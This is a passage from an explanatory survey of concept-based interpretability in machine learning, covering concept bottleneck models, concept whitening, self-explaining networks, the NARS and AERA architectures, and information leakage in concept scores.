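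Saving money by accepting less accurate labels is riskier. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped some of the bird attribute labels at random before training. The model identified 74.3% of the birds when trained on clean labels, 50.4% when 20% of the labels were flipped, and 4.0% when 40% were flipped. With 40% flipped, it still got 85.4% of the attributes right, but a model that always answered "no" would get about 80% right, because only about a fifth of the attributes apply to a typical bird.

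Correcting the concepts after training couldn't make up for bad labels. With every concept corrected, the model trained on clean labels identified 99.8% of the birds, while the model trained with 40% of labels flipped identified only 53.1%. Models trained on bad labels also lost much more accuracy when the expert made a mistake.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger in practice. Randomly flipping 50% of the labels would make them worthless, so 40% is extreme, and real annotators' mistakes tend to be concentrated in the hard attributes. In a second dataset, of animals, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points. Most of the damage to the bird model came from the vulnerable attributes, about 23% of the total. Park and colleagues suggest that experts should first correct the concepts with the most uncertain predictions, as these are often the vulnerable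 ones.

#### Labels from other AI models

Many recent systems use no human labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. If there is no list of concepts yet, developers use a large language model to suggest features that would help tell the classes apart. A vision-language model, which has learned to match images with text, then labels the training images. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a phrase such as "red wings" into embeddings, and the cosine similarity between them becomes the concept score. Other systems use a detection model to determine whether the feature is present and where. Finally, the encoder learns to reproduce these labels, and a linear predictor learns to predict the class from the concepts.

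The labels take only computing time to produce, but they can differ considerably from experts' labels, even when experts wrote the concept descriptions. Debole and colleagues also found that, as with reasoning shortcuts, a model can give accurate answers while its concepts are poor. The lists of concepts have faults too. According to Cagliyan and colleagues, language models often propose concepts from class names alone, and some of these concepts, such as where a bird breeds, can't be seen in a photograph.

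A compromise is to have people label a few images and use a vision-language model to extend those labels to the rest. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, do this with a Gaussian process for each concept. This is a statistical method that estimates the concept for a new image from labelled images with similar embeddings. The similarity between two embeddings z and z′ is proportional to

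exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

where ρ is a length that the method learns from the data. An image at distance ρ gets about 61% of the maximum similarity, and one at distance 3ρ about 1%. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, so it can request labels for the concepts where they would help most.

The table gives two F1 scores for each dataset, the first for the answer and the second for the concepts. Missed cases and false alarms both lower an F1 score, and a perfect score is 1. The faces task is to predict gender from attributes such as hair colour. The skin task is to predict whether a lesion is malignant, with seven types of lesion as the concepts.

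| Concept labels | Birds | Faces | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all training images | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.65 |
| CLIP only (the "label-free" method) | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.99 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.42 |
| People, 340 images | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| People, 340 images, extended with CLIP | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.98 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

The label-free bird model identifies species almost as well as the fully labelled one, but its concept scores are worse than chance. Given one bird with an attribute and one without, it scores the bird with the attribute higher only about 45% of the time. An explanation built from those scores would be worthless, even when the model identified the species correctly. Another method without human labels, which uses a detection model, reached 79% for the bird concepts, so the choice of labelling model matters a great deal.

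The compromise looks worthwhile. For the birds, 340 images need at most about 38,000 individual labels, compared with roughly 540,000 for the full training set. It also scored higher on the answer, but this doesn't show that fewer labels are better, because the fully labelled model didn't have CLIP's embeddings. On the faces, full labelling still gave clearly better concepts.

### Concept whitening

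A bottleneck prevents the predictor from using anything outside the list. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) proposed a looser arrangement that reserves certain directions inside an ordinary network for chosen concepts.

One can picture the activations at a layer as a cloud of points, one for each image. In an ordinary network, the cloud may be off-centre and stretched, so the directions towards pictures of beds and pictures of airplanes can nearly coincide. Concept whitening replaces the layer's usual normalisation step with

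z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

Subtracting the mean μ centres the cloud. The matrix W, which satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ for the covariance matrix Σ, then stretches and squeezes the cloud until every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated. Any rotation preserves these properties, so the developers can choose the rotation Q that puts the example images for the first concept as far as possible along the first axis, those for the second along the second axis, and so on.

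The examples can come from a separate collection, such as cropped photographs of beds, so nobody has to label concepts in the main training data. Training focuses mostly on the main task and adjusts Q once every 20 batches. Chen and colleagues added the module to four existing scene-classification networks. After one more pass through the training data, accuracy was within one percentage point of the original. The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 in a standard network to 0.05.

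The concept an axis represents still depends on the layer. In the 16th layer of one network, the images furthest along the "airplane" axis matched the label. In the 2nd layer, they were mostly white or grey objects on a blue background, because the network had not yet done enough computation to recognise an airplane.

Whitening also doesn't force the prediction through the named concepts. If developers reserve three axes for concepts, the later layers receive all the unnamed axes as well, so the concepts may account for little of the output. A user can correct a bottleneck model by typing in a new value for a concept, but whitening wasn't designed for this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 26 concept-based networks and lists a method of human correction for all but two, one of which is concept whitening.

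The method has been used in materials science, where researchers can often calculate concepts instead of labelling them. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (Joseph, Kiem and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a family of layered crystals. The network had to distinguish between three ways of stacking the layers, and its concepts were angles between atoms. It was right in 84.94% of cases, compared with 85.58% for the same network with ordinary normalisation.

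For the harder task of predicting magnetic order, Joseph and colleagues used nine physical quantities as concepts and reached 82.6% accuracy. They measured how well the network's axes matched these quantities using R², the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. R² was about 0.6 for the concepts based on electron counts and 0.4–0.5 for magnetic coupling strengths. An axis named for a coupling strength therefore leaves at least half of that quantity's variation unexplained, and a physicist who took the name literally would often be misled.

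### Shani's map for language models

These experiments use fairly small networks with one narrow task each. Shani classifies the ways to design concepts into large language models by the source of the concepts and the stage at which they enter. Internal concepts come from the model's own representations, while external ones come from human-made resources such as knowledge graphs (databases of facts about how things are related). The table gives an example for each combination of source and stage.

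| Stage | Internal source | External source |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict one shared target for different wordings of the same meaning | Add knowledge about named entities to the training |
| Architecture | A bottleneck with concepts derived from the model | A bottleneck with concepts that people defined |
| Inference (while the model writes) | Group possible next words into concepts | Let a knowledge graph guide the reasoning |
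| After training | Look for features with a sparse autoencoder | Check a finished answer against a knowledge graph |

The two choices are independent, so developers can use the same concepts at several stages. Changing the training objective takes comparatively few resources but leaves the inside of the model opaque. Building concepts into the architecture lets people find and edit them directly, but requires the most invasive changes. Working with concepts during inference leaves the trained model mostly unchanged but makes it slower. Shani finds surprisingly little work on this last option, and suggests that researchers working on different stages often pursue the same goal under different names without noticing.

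Shani proposes the map without testing it in an experiment or saying which option is best. The map's first axis also leaves out the common case where a language model writes the concept list for a separate image classifier. Those concepts come neither from the classifier's own representations nor from a resource that people made.

Explicit concepts don't automatically combine sensibly. A model might have concepts for "red" and "wing" and still fail to combine them into the concept of a red wing. Shani regards rules for combining concepts as an open problem at every stage.

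### Whose concepts?

Shani also asks who should decide where one concept ends and the next begins. Concepts that people impose are easier to inspect, and users can correct them because they already know what the words mean. But if developers fix the concepts too early, the model may miss distinctions it would otherwise have learned. For example, in a species with mostly black males and brown females, the majority vote on the bird attributes could label every bird as black, so the training labels would omit a difference that is plain in the photographs.

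Most of the bottleneck model's errors on the birds seem to come from misreading the photographs rather than from a short list of attributes. When Park and colleagues corrected every attribute, the cleanly trained model identified almost every bird, so the 112 attributes are enough to separate the species. Whenever a bottleneck model is less accurate than a standard one, developers can check its list in the same way, by giving the predictor the correct concept values. If the answers are still poor, the list may be missing something. The check is more convincing when people have labelled each image separately, because the majority vote makes the bird list look better than it is.

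One alternative to a fixed list of concepts is free text. Cagliyan and colleagues have a model describe each image in several captions, remove the class names, and train a second network to identify the class from the text alone. The second network correctly identified about 77% of the birds. Users can read and edit the captions, but they can't see how the network gets from the caption to the species, because it is an ordinary language network with no named concepts. In a test on often-confused species, adding one typical phrase for the correct species to the captions raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. This shows that the text influences the answer, but it doesn't show that a user could have found the mistake, because whoever chose the phrase had to know the species already.

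A more radical objection is that people may not have the right words for a system's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and that a familiar label hides the difference. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has studied yet.

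Hewitt and colleagues draw their best evidence from games. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues consider the general idea behind the move still unexplained. Later, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title. If such players had to learn these concepts from a machine, a committee of experts would probably not have listed them in advance.

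Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such a machine does. Others expect it to close by itself as models improve, since models already handle far more human concepts than they used to. In reply to those who think existing words are enough, Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may always be possible to describe a new concept at length, but they find this impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form the word "courthouse".

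That is a good argument for convenience but a weaker one for inspection, since an auditor can work with a long description if it is accurate. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders already describe activations in ordinary English. Their descriptions are incomplete, but a lack of words is only one possible reason.

Hewitt and colleagues' experiment also doesn't settle the matter. They added a new word to Google's language model Gemma and trained only that word's embedding, so that it stood for what Gemma rates as a good answer. When they asked for extremely good answers in this sense, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for extremely "not good" ones. The new word clearly influences the model, but Hewitt and colleagues needed only ordinary English to explain what they learned from it. They report that the good answers are effusive and that the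 bad ones include refusals.

The limits of human vocabulary probably matter more for some tasks than for others. Radiologists grade a knee by its bone spurs and joint space, so a list of those findings covers most of what the grade means. But a chess program can win with ideas that no player has named, which a list of players' concepts would leave out.

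## Can a system form its own concepts and keep them open to correction?

A fixed list of concepts can go out of date. Suppose attackers start hiding links in QR codes after the engineers have trained the phishing filter. None of its three concepts covers QR codes, so the filter can't treat them as a warning sign until somebody notices the attacks, adds a concept and labels examples. A filter that formed its own concepts might pick up the pattern sooner. But nobody would have named or checked the new concept, and it might stand for something else, such as large images in general. People would need a way to correct it.

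### Learned concepts with changing weights

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started with a linear formula like the one in the phishing filter and made it more flexible. They let the weights depend on the input, and they let the network learn the concepts. The output is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

One part of the network computes how strongly each concept hᵢ is present in the input x, and another computes its weight θᵢ(x). The explanation lists these values and weights, which the network also uses to compute its output.

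Weights that change with the input are useful because a filter could give time pressure a weight of 2 in emails from strangers and 0.5 in emails from the employee's manager. But they also create a loophole. If the network has a single concept that always equals 1, the output is just θ₁(x), which can be any opaque network, so the explanation is worthless.

To close the loophole, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a stability penalty to the training loss:

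λ × ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf(x) is the gradient of the output, and J(x) contains the gradients of the concepts. If the weights stayed fixed, the two terms would be equal and the penalty would be zero. So the penalty measures how much of the change in the output comes from changes in the weights. With the constant concept, J is zero, so the penalty is zero only if the output doesn't depend on the input. With useful concepts, the weights can still differ between very different emails, but they should hardly change between two similar ones.

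The penalty only slightly reduced the network's accuracy on handwritten digits, from 99.1% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting tested. The network's explanations were also much more stable than those of post-hoc methods. Adding a little noise to an image visibly changed some of the post-hoc explanations, even though the prediction hardly changed.

To make the concepts informative, training also requires that a decoder can rebuild the input from them, and it favours using only a few at a time. The concepts have no names, so a user sees the training examples in which each one is strongest. For one digit concept, these examples had the diagonal strokes typical of a 7. On small colour photographs, the concepts were mostly colours and simple patterns such as stripes. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background had caused the error. That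 is useful to an engineer, but few people would choose "blue background" as a concept for recognising deer.

A user can remove a concept by setting its weight to zero, which changes the output by exactly that concept's contribution. Editing the email itself has a less predictable effect, because the weights may change along with the concept. The network's best result against a simple model was in reproducing COMPAS risk ratings, where it reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. This result is little evidence about learned concepts, because the "concepts" in that test were just the columns of the original data.

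### Taking concepts from a trained network

Another approach is to train an ordinary network and then build a bottleneck from what it has learned. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) did this with CLIP. It used a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's activations into features, and named each feature after the closest match in a large list of phrases.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to other vision networks in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They argue that a list of concepts written in advance may omit some that the task requires or include some that the images can't show, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions.

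De Santis and colleagues also start with a sparse autoencoder and discard features that are rarely active. For each remaining feature, they show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and the model writes a short name for the feature. They don't allow names of classes, such as bird species. A program merges names with nearly the same meaning, and GPT-4.1 then marks each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. The researchers use these labels to train a new layer that predicts the concepts from the original network's activations. Finally, a linear formula predicts the class from the concepts.

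They limited the formula so that, on average, five concepts made up at least 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring plus and minus signs. The table compares the result with the original networks and with the best of the earlier concept methods they tested under the same limit. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Accuracy | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
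|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Best earlier concept method | 69.1% | 64.6% | 62.2% |

The new method clearly outperforms the earlier ones but scores three to seven percentage points below the original networks. De Santis acknowledges this trade-off in MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026).

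In one case, the skin model wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. Its explanation listed "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which weren't in the image. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

The names are less certain than the arithmetic. De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis about what a feature does, so they train a new layer on labelled images instead of using the autoencoder's features directly. The resulting concepts fit their names better but stay less close to what the original network had learned. GPT-4.1's labels are also imperfect. In a test on bird attributes, they matched the human labels 69% of the time when GPT-4.1 judged 25 images at once, and 74% when it judged them one by one. Errors in the human labels may explain some of the disagreement. For ImageNet, judging images one by one would raise the cost from about $370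 to $9,250.

High accuracy doesn't confirm that the concept names are correct either. De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and repeated the labelling and training. The real names gave higher accuracy with about five concepts per prediction, but the random phrases did about as well with ten or more.

The new model computes its answers from the named concepts, so its explanations are part of its own computation. But they are post hoc as explanations of the original network, because the autoencoder and GPT-4.1 played no part in training it. The gap in accuracy between the two models means they must disagree on at least 3% of the bird photographs and more than 6% of the skin images. As in the phishing filter, the layers before the concepts remain opaque.

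### Four requirements for a system that explains what it learns

These networks learn concepts but store the relations between those concepts as weights. Some researchers instead build systems that store what they learn as explicit statements. Rörbeck set out four requirements for such a system to generate explanations on its own.

To form its own concepts and keep them open to correction, a system needs causal knowledge, and it must keep acquiring it because the environment may change. It must be able to inspect, evaluate and modify its own knowledge, and estimate how confident it is in each thing it has learned. For example, a model that always predicts heads because heads has come up slightly more often is less useful than one that predicts heads with 52% confidence. The system must also be able to reason, so that it can derive new knowledge from what it already has.

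Rörbeck compared four existing architectures. One of them, SOAR, stores readable rules but tunes its preferences between actions by trial and error, which leaves little record of why it came to prefer one action over another. Rörbeck considered NARS and AERA the most promising.

### How NARS represents beliefs

The computer scientist Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, on the assumption that a system never has enough knowledge or computing power, so every belief stays open to revision. NARS stores beliefs as statements in a formal language called Narsese, such as "robin → bird", meaning that a robin is a kind of bird.

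Every statement has a frequency and a confidence. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) defines frequency as the share of the evidence that supports the statement, and confidence as n/(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is a constant. For example, if k = 1, the statement "dogs are black" has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5 after one black dog. After ten dogs, eight of them black, the frequency is 0.8 and the confidence is about 0.91.

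NARS combines statements to answer questions. In one of Rörbeck's examples, the statements are that robins and gulls are birds, that gulls and swans swim, and that robins are similar to swans. Asked whether robins swim, NARS should conclude that they probably do. The answer is wrong, but a person can find the statements behind it and add evidence about birds that don't swim.

Two recent projects leave much about NARS untested. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates reasoning problems from ordinary language and runs them in a practical version of NARS. Its benchmark keeps only the problems for which NARS gives the expected answer, so it can't measure how often NARS would fail on new ones. *DriftScript* (2026), a language for programming NARS agents, doesn't address the highest of the nine levels of Wang's logic, which covers self-monitoring.

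### A hand, a cube and a sphere

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, stores its knowledge in many very small models. Each model links a cause on its left side to an effect on its right side. If AERA detects the cause, it predicts the effect. If the effect is a goal, AERA works backwards to find a cause that would bring it about.

In Rörbeck's main example, AERA controls a simulated robot hand that can move, grab and release. The hand is holding a cube, and the goal is to bring a sphere to position 15. AERA describes situations by combining several facts into a composite state. One such state holds when the hand is empty and in the same place as an object that isn't a hand. Four pieces of knowledge matter here:

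| Left side | Right side |
|---|---|
| The hand is empty and in the same place as an object | The grabbing model applies |
| Command: grab | The object is attached to the hand |
| Command: release | The hand is empty |
| Command: move | The hand is in a new position |

The hand first has to let go of the cube. When AERA issues the release command, the command matches the left side of the release model, so AERA predicts that the hand will be empty. A user can trace this prediction in a separate program, the visualiser, which shows the release command and the model that linked it to the prediction.

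The user can trace an action in the same way. AERA starts from the goal of having the sphere at position 15, derives the subgoal of having the hand at position 0, and from that derives the command to move the hand by −25. These steps explain why the hand moved, and AERA used the same steps to select the command.

In this example, AERA is traceable and supplies most of the material for a self-explanation, but a person still has to look up the steps and put the explanation together. Rörbeck finds it "quite conceivable" that AERA could learn to explain itself if it had a goal to do so, but doesn't demonstrate it.

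### How small the demonstrations are

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA's best-known experiments, which are more ambitious. An AERA system watched two people in a simulated video call and then took over either person's role. In the first experiment, an interviewer asked an interviewee to move five coloured blocks and balls around a table. After watching for about two and a half minutes, AERA made no mistakes in either role. The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with six objects and a vocabulary of 100 words. AERA needed about 20 hours of observation, and Nivel and colleagues again found no mistakes.

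That is impressive for a system that stores what it learns in explicit models, especially since nobody gave it a grammar for the second interview. It also interrupted a slow interviewee when it predicted the interview would run over time. But the tests were narrow. The two people in the first experiment were developers of the system, and Nivel and colleagues checked for mistakes by watching the videos themselves. The 100-word limit existed partly because the speech recogniser made too many errors without it.

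AERA was also given some of its concepts. Its developers wrote a "seed" that included types of object, colours, basic commands and models of what those commands do. The seed contained the knowledge that grabbing links a hand to an object. AERA learned to combine such pieces, for example that it could get an object moved by asking the other person, or that "it" referred to the object under discussion. The system could also model its own operation, but the interviews didn't use this ability.

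To provide richer explanations, Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson (2024) later proposed in *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* that AERA should record arguments for and against each plan. In their example, an agent on its way to fetch water sees a dark shape that could be a snake, and throws a stone to see whether it moves. If asked why, the agent can answer that a snake would block the path to the water. The example illustrates a design rather than a test of a finished system. At the time, AERA couldn't handle conflicting goals or competing ways to reach the same goal, and the researchers were adding the arguments to address this. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* still describes the system as under development.

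### Are neural networks interpretable at best?

Rörbeck claims that neural networks can at best be interpretable, partly because people have to explain them afterwards. Most networks do need this, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already built one in 2018 that produces its explanation as it computes the answer. A person still has to work out what its concepts mean.

A network can also use its own explanations to improve. In *Learning by Self-Explaining*, Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues pair a learner with an internal critic. In one version, the learner identifies concepts in an image and proposes logical explanations, for example that a bird is a bluebird because it is small and has blue wings. The critic estimates how well each explanation fits the images of that class and selects the best one. The learner then trains on both the original task and the selected explanation. Stammer and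 colleagues report that this can improve accuracy on new images and reduce reliance on misleading shortcuts. This method gives a neural system at least a limited form of the self-inspection that Rörbeck requires.

Rörbeck's other argument, that networks learn associations and not causes, also applies to NARS. Whenever NARS observes A and then B, it counts this as evidence for "A leads to B". If it heard a cock crow before every sunrise, it would become very confident that crowing leads to sunrise. AERA's models are called causal, but in the interviews it learned them by watching, so it also had to guess at causes from the order of events. It could test those guesses only later, by acting on them.

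So the claim is too strong if applied to all neural networks. The advantage of NARS and AERA is that people can read their individual beliefs, including the wrong ones. But these systems have shown this only on small problems, whereas the network of De Santis and colleagues sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

### Naming, vetoing, editing and merging

If nobody chose a concept in advance, people can control it only after it forms, and the simplest way is to name it. In the network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the name doesn't affect the computation, so a wrong name misleads the user but leaves the output unchanged. The same is true of naming one of the unnamed concepts in the language model Steerling-8B. In the method of De Santis and colleagues, however, GPT-4.1 uses the name to label the training images, so changing the name and repeating the process can change the concept itself.

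People can also veto a concept, either for one decision, as with the skin lesion, or for the whole model. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) automates part of this by having a language model score the extracted concepts and dropping those with low scores, such as concepts that describe only the background. But a veto works only if the concept is named correctly. De Santis and colleagues found that their skin model used some concepts named after skin tone. They suspect that GPT-4.1 misread images in which the skin around a mole was highlighted. A hospital that removed "skin tone" might therefore remove information about the edge of the mole. If it then retrained the model, other concepts could also start to carry the information it had meant to remove.

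Editing a concept means changing what it responds to. With a neural concept layer, developers can correct the labels and retrain the layer. In NARS, a user can add evidence, but a well-supported belief changes slowly. If eight of ten observed dogs were black, it takes seven more dogs of other colours to bring the frequency of black dogs below 0.5. If 8,000 of 10,000 were black, it takes more than 6,000.

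AERA's models are readable, but Nivel and colleagues designed it so that an outside operator can't control it directly. An operator can only give it instructions, which it evaluates using its existing knowledge. The designers can protect its basic goals from being rewritten, but that doesn't let a user correct a particular concept. By the definition used here, AERA's concepts are open to inspection but only partly controllable.

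Merging two concepts is useful when they are duplicates, but it can erase a real difference. Annotators find it hard to distinguish a red belly from a rufous (reddish-brown) one. Combining the two would make the labels more consistent, but it would also make it harder to tell apart species that differ mainly in that colour.

A correction also has to last as the system keeps learning. AERA adds new models when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. If an engineer deletes a model but the pattern behind it is still in the data, AERA may learn the model again. To prevent this, the system would have to keep a record of rejected models and detect slightly different versions of them.

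## Does a concept mean what its label says?

People can correct a concept sensibly only if they know what it stands for. But a label can be wrong without causing visible errors in the system's answers. The concept variable may carry information that the label doesn't mention, which is called leakage, or it may track something else altogether.

### How one number can carry a hidden signal

Suppose a classifier has to tell song sparrows from Lincoln's sparrows using a single concept, "striped chest". Both species have striped chests, so the concept should be useless. But Lincoln's sparrows have finer stripes, which the encoder detects with less confidence, so it gives them a score of about 0.6 and song sparrows about 0.9. A predictor trained on these scores can learn the formula 20 × score − 15. A score of 0.9 then gives 3, or a 95% probability of a song sparrow, and 0.6 gives −3, or 5%.

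Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept counts as correct for every bird, and the predicted species is correct too. But a striped chest doesn't explain the choice between two birds that both have one. And if an expert sees the 0.6, confirms that the chest is striped and sets the concept to 1, the sum rises to 5 and the classifier misclassifies the Lincoln's sparrow as a song sparrow with 99% probability.

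*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c the correct concept values and ĉ the predicted ones. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, measured in bits. If the two sparrows are equally common, knowing that the chest is striped leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss. Knowing the score as well leaves none, so the score leaks 1 bit.

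### Experiments that revealed leakage

Joint training rewards leakage, because any hint about the answer lowers the task loss. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* measured this on the knee X-rays by training models that had only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the grade from the correct value of a single concept gave an error of 0.59–0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had an error of only 0.44–0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Their single concept value must therefore have carried much more information than the concept it was named after. Independently trained models had about the same error as predictions from the correct values.

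*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that leakage also occurs when the encoder learns the concepts first, with no information about the task. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", so a predictor given only the correct values could do no better than a 50% guess. When given the encoder's scores instead, the predictor reached 69% accuracy. The scores depend on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so they carry some information about its shape.

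Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones, defined by random boundaries through the space of possible images. The table shows how often a predictor could tell odd from even when given either the correct yes-or-no values of these concepts or an encoder's scores for them.

| Random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
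| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a list of concepts is relevant to the task. The same effect probably explains why "bird pizza" and other random phrases worked so well in De Santis and colleagues' test.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer only when they agree, so the best possible accuracy without leakage is 75%. With a weak enough concept loss, the jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Adding a spare, unnamed concept to absorb the missing information didn't reliably help, because the two named concepts still leaked and the spare one didn't consistently learn the third number.

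### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it. Both sparrows then get a 1, and the hidden signal disappears. Independent training also helps, because a predictor trained only on correct values never learns what 0.6 means. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats models that combine rounding with independent training as free of leakage by definition.

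These models are often less accurate, and the encoder may still use the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used gradients to map which parts of an image influenced the concept "wing pattern", and the maps covered the whole bird, even for the independently trained model. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly found that models could predict an attribute of a body part without seeing that part. Gradient maps can mislead, but the labels plausibly explain these results. The majority vote gave every crow the same attributes, so an encoder can recognise a crow by its beak and still predict its wing pattern correctly.

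Raising λ, the weight of the concept loss, reduces leakage, but in Parisini and colleagues' experiments leakage levelled off above zero, and the models often learned the task poorly when λ exceeded about 10. A simple final formula makes an explanation easier to read, but it can also increase leakage, which makes the concepts harder to trust. If the true relation between the concepts and the answer isn't a weighted sum, but the developers allow only a weighted sum, training tends to push the missing part of the relation into the concept scores. This happened in seven of nine comparisons.

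Another option is to penalise the extra information directly. Concept whitening makes the axes uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still determine each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has zero correlation with its own square. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network on digits and could still predict each of three concepts from any of its axes. They recommend minimising the mutual information between concepts, a measure of any kind of dependence, only when the concepts really are independent. Many aren't, such as wing and tail colour in birds. A bird with black wings often has a black tail, and a penalty that ignored this would distort both concepts.

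Cagliyan and colleagues call their caption model leakage-free because the second network receives only text, not image data. But a caption can still leak information, much as a score can. If the captioning model describes one species in longer sentences, the second network can learn to identify that species by sentence length without readers noticing.

### Concept embedding models

A single score has little room for information, which limits both leakage and accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept a vector, for example of 16 numbers. The network computes two vectors from the image for each concept, c⁺ for the case that the concept is present and c⁻ for the case that it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present and passes a mixture to the predictor:

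ĉ = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

An expert who knows that the concept is present sets p to 1, so the predictor receives only c⁺. To make such corrections effective, the developers randomly replace p with the correct value during training, in a quarter of cases in the main experiments.

The gain in accuracy can be large. The concept embedding model beat even an ordinary network without concepts at sorting celebrity photographs into 256 classes, using just six yes-or-no concepts. Six yes-or-no values allow only 64 combinations, too few to separate 256 classes, so much of the information must have come from somewhere other than the labels.

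Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, among birds with white wings, the "white wings" vectors for birds of the same species lie close together. They see this as a sign that the model has learned something richer than the label. But it also means that the vector can reveal the species, and an expert who sets p to 1 can't check what else c⁺ contains. The models also tolerated a few wrong corrections without losing much accuracy, probably because even the wrong vector carries information about the answer. This protects users from their own mistakes, but it also suggests that the predictor depends less on the concept than the explanation implies.

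Parisini and colleagues conclude that concept embedding models rely heavily on leakage. They point out that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves accuracy essentially unchanged. A stronger concept loss reduces leakage between concepts in ordinary bottleneck models, but increased it in concept embedding models. On the birds and one artificial dataset, they found that of a concept's two vectors, the one matching the truth carried more information about the answer. Correcting a concept can then improve the answer simply because it selects the more informative vector. They found no such effect on three other datasets.

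### Should developers try to remove all leakage?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that most real concept lists are incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. In a bird identification task with only 22 of the 112 attributes, an independently trained model identified 48% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73% and predicted the concepts almost as well.

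Corrections usually have little or no effect on such hybrid models, because the predictor can use the unnamed values instead. Espinosa Zarlenga made corrections work by adding a loss term that penalises wrong answers when all the named concepts have their correct values. With this term, an average of 4.3 of the hybrid model's five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent model, compared with 2.0 without it. Two independent models with different random starts shared 4.5.

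This is good evidence that the hybrid still uses its named concepts in much the same way. It doesn't show how much of each answer comes from the 500 unnamed values, since many small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the objection to leakage is unfalsifiable without a measurable definition of interpretability. The coverage condition provides such a definition, in which the residual is the contribution of the unnamed values.

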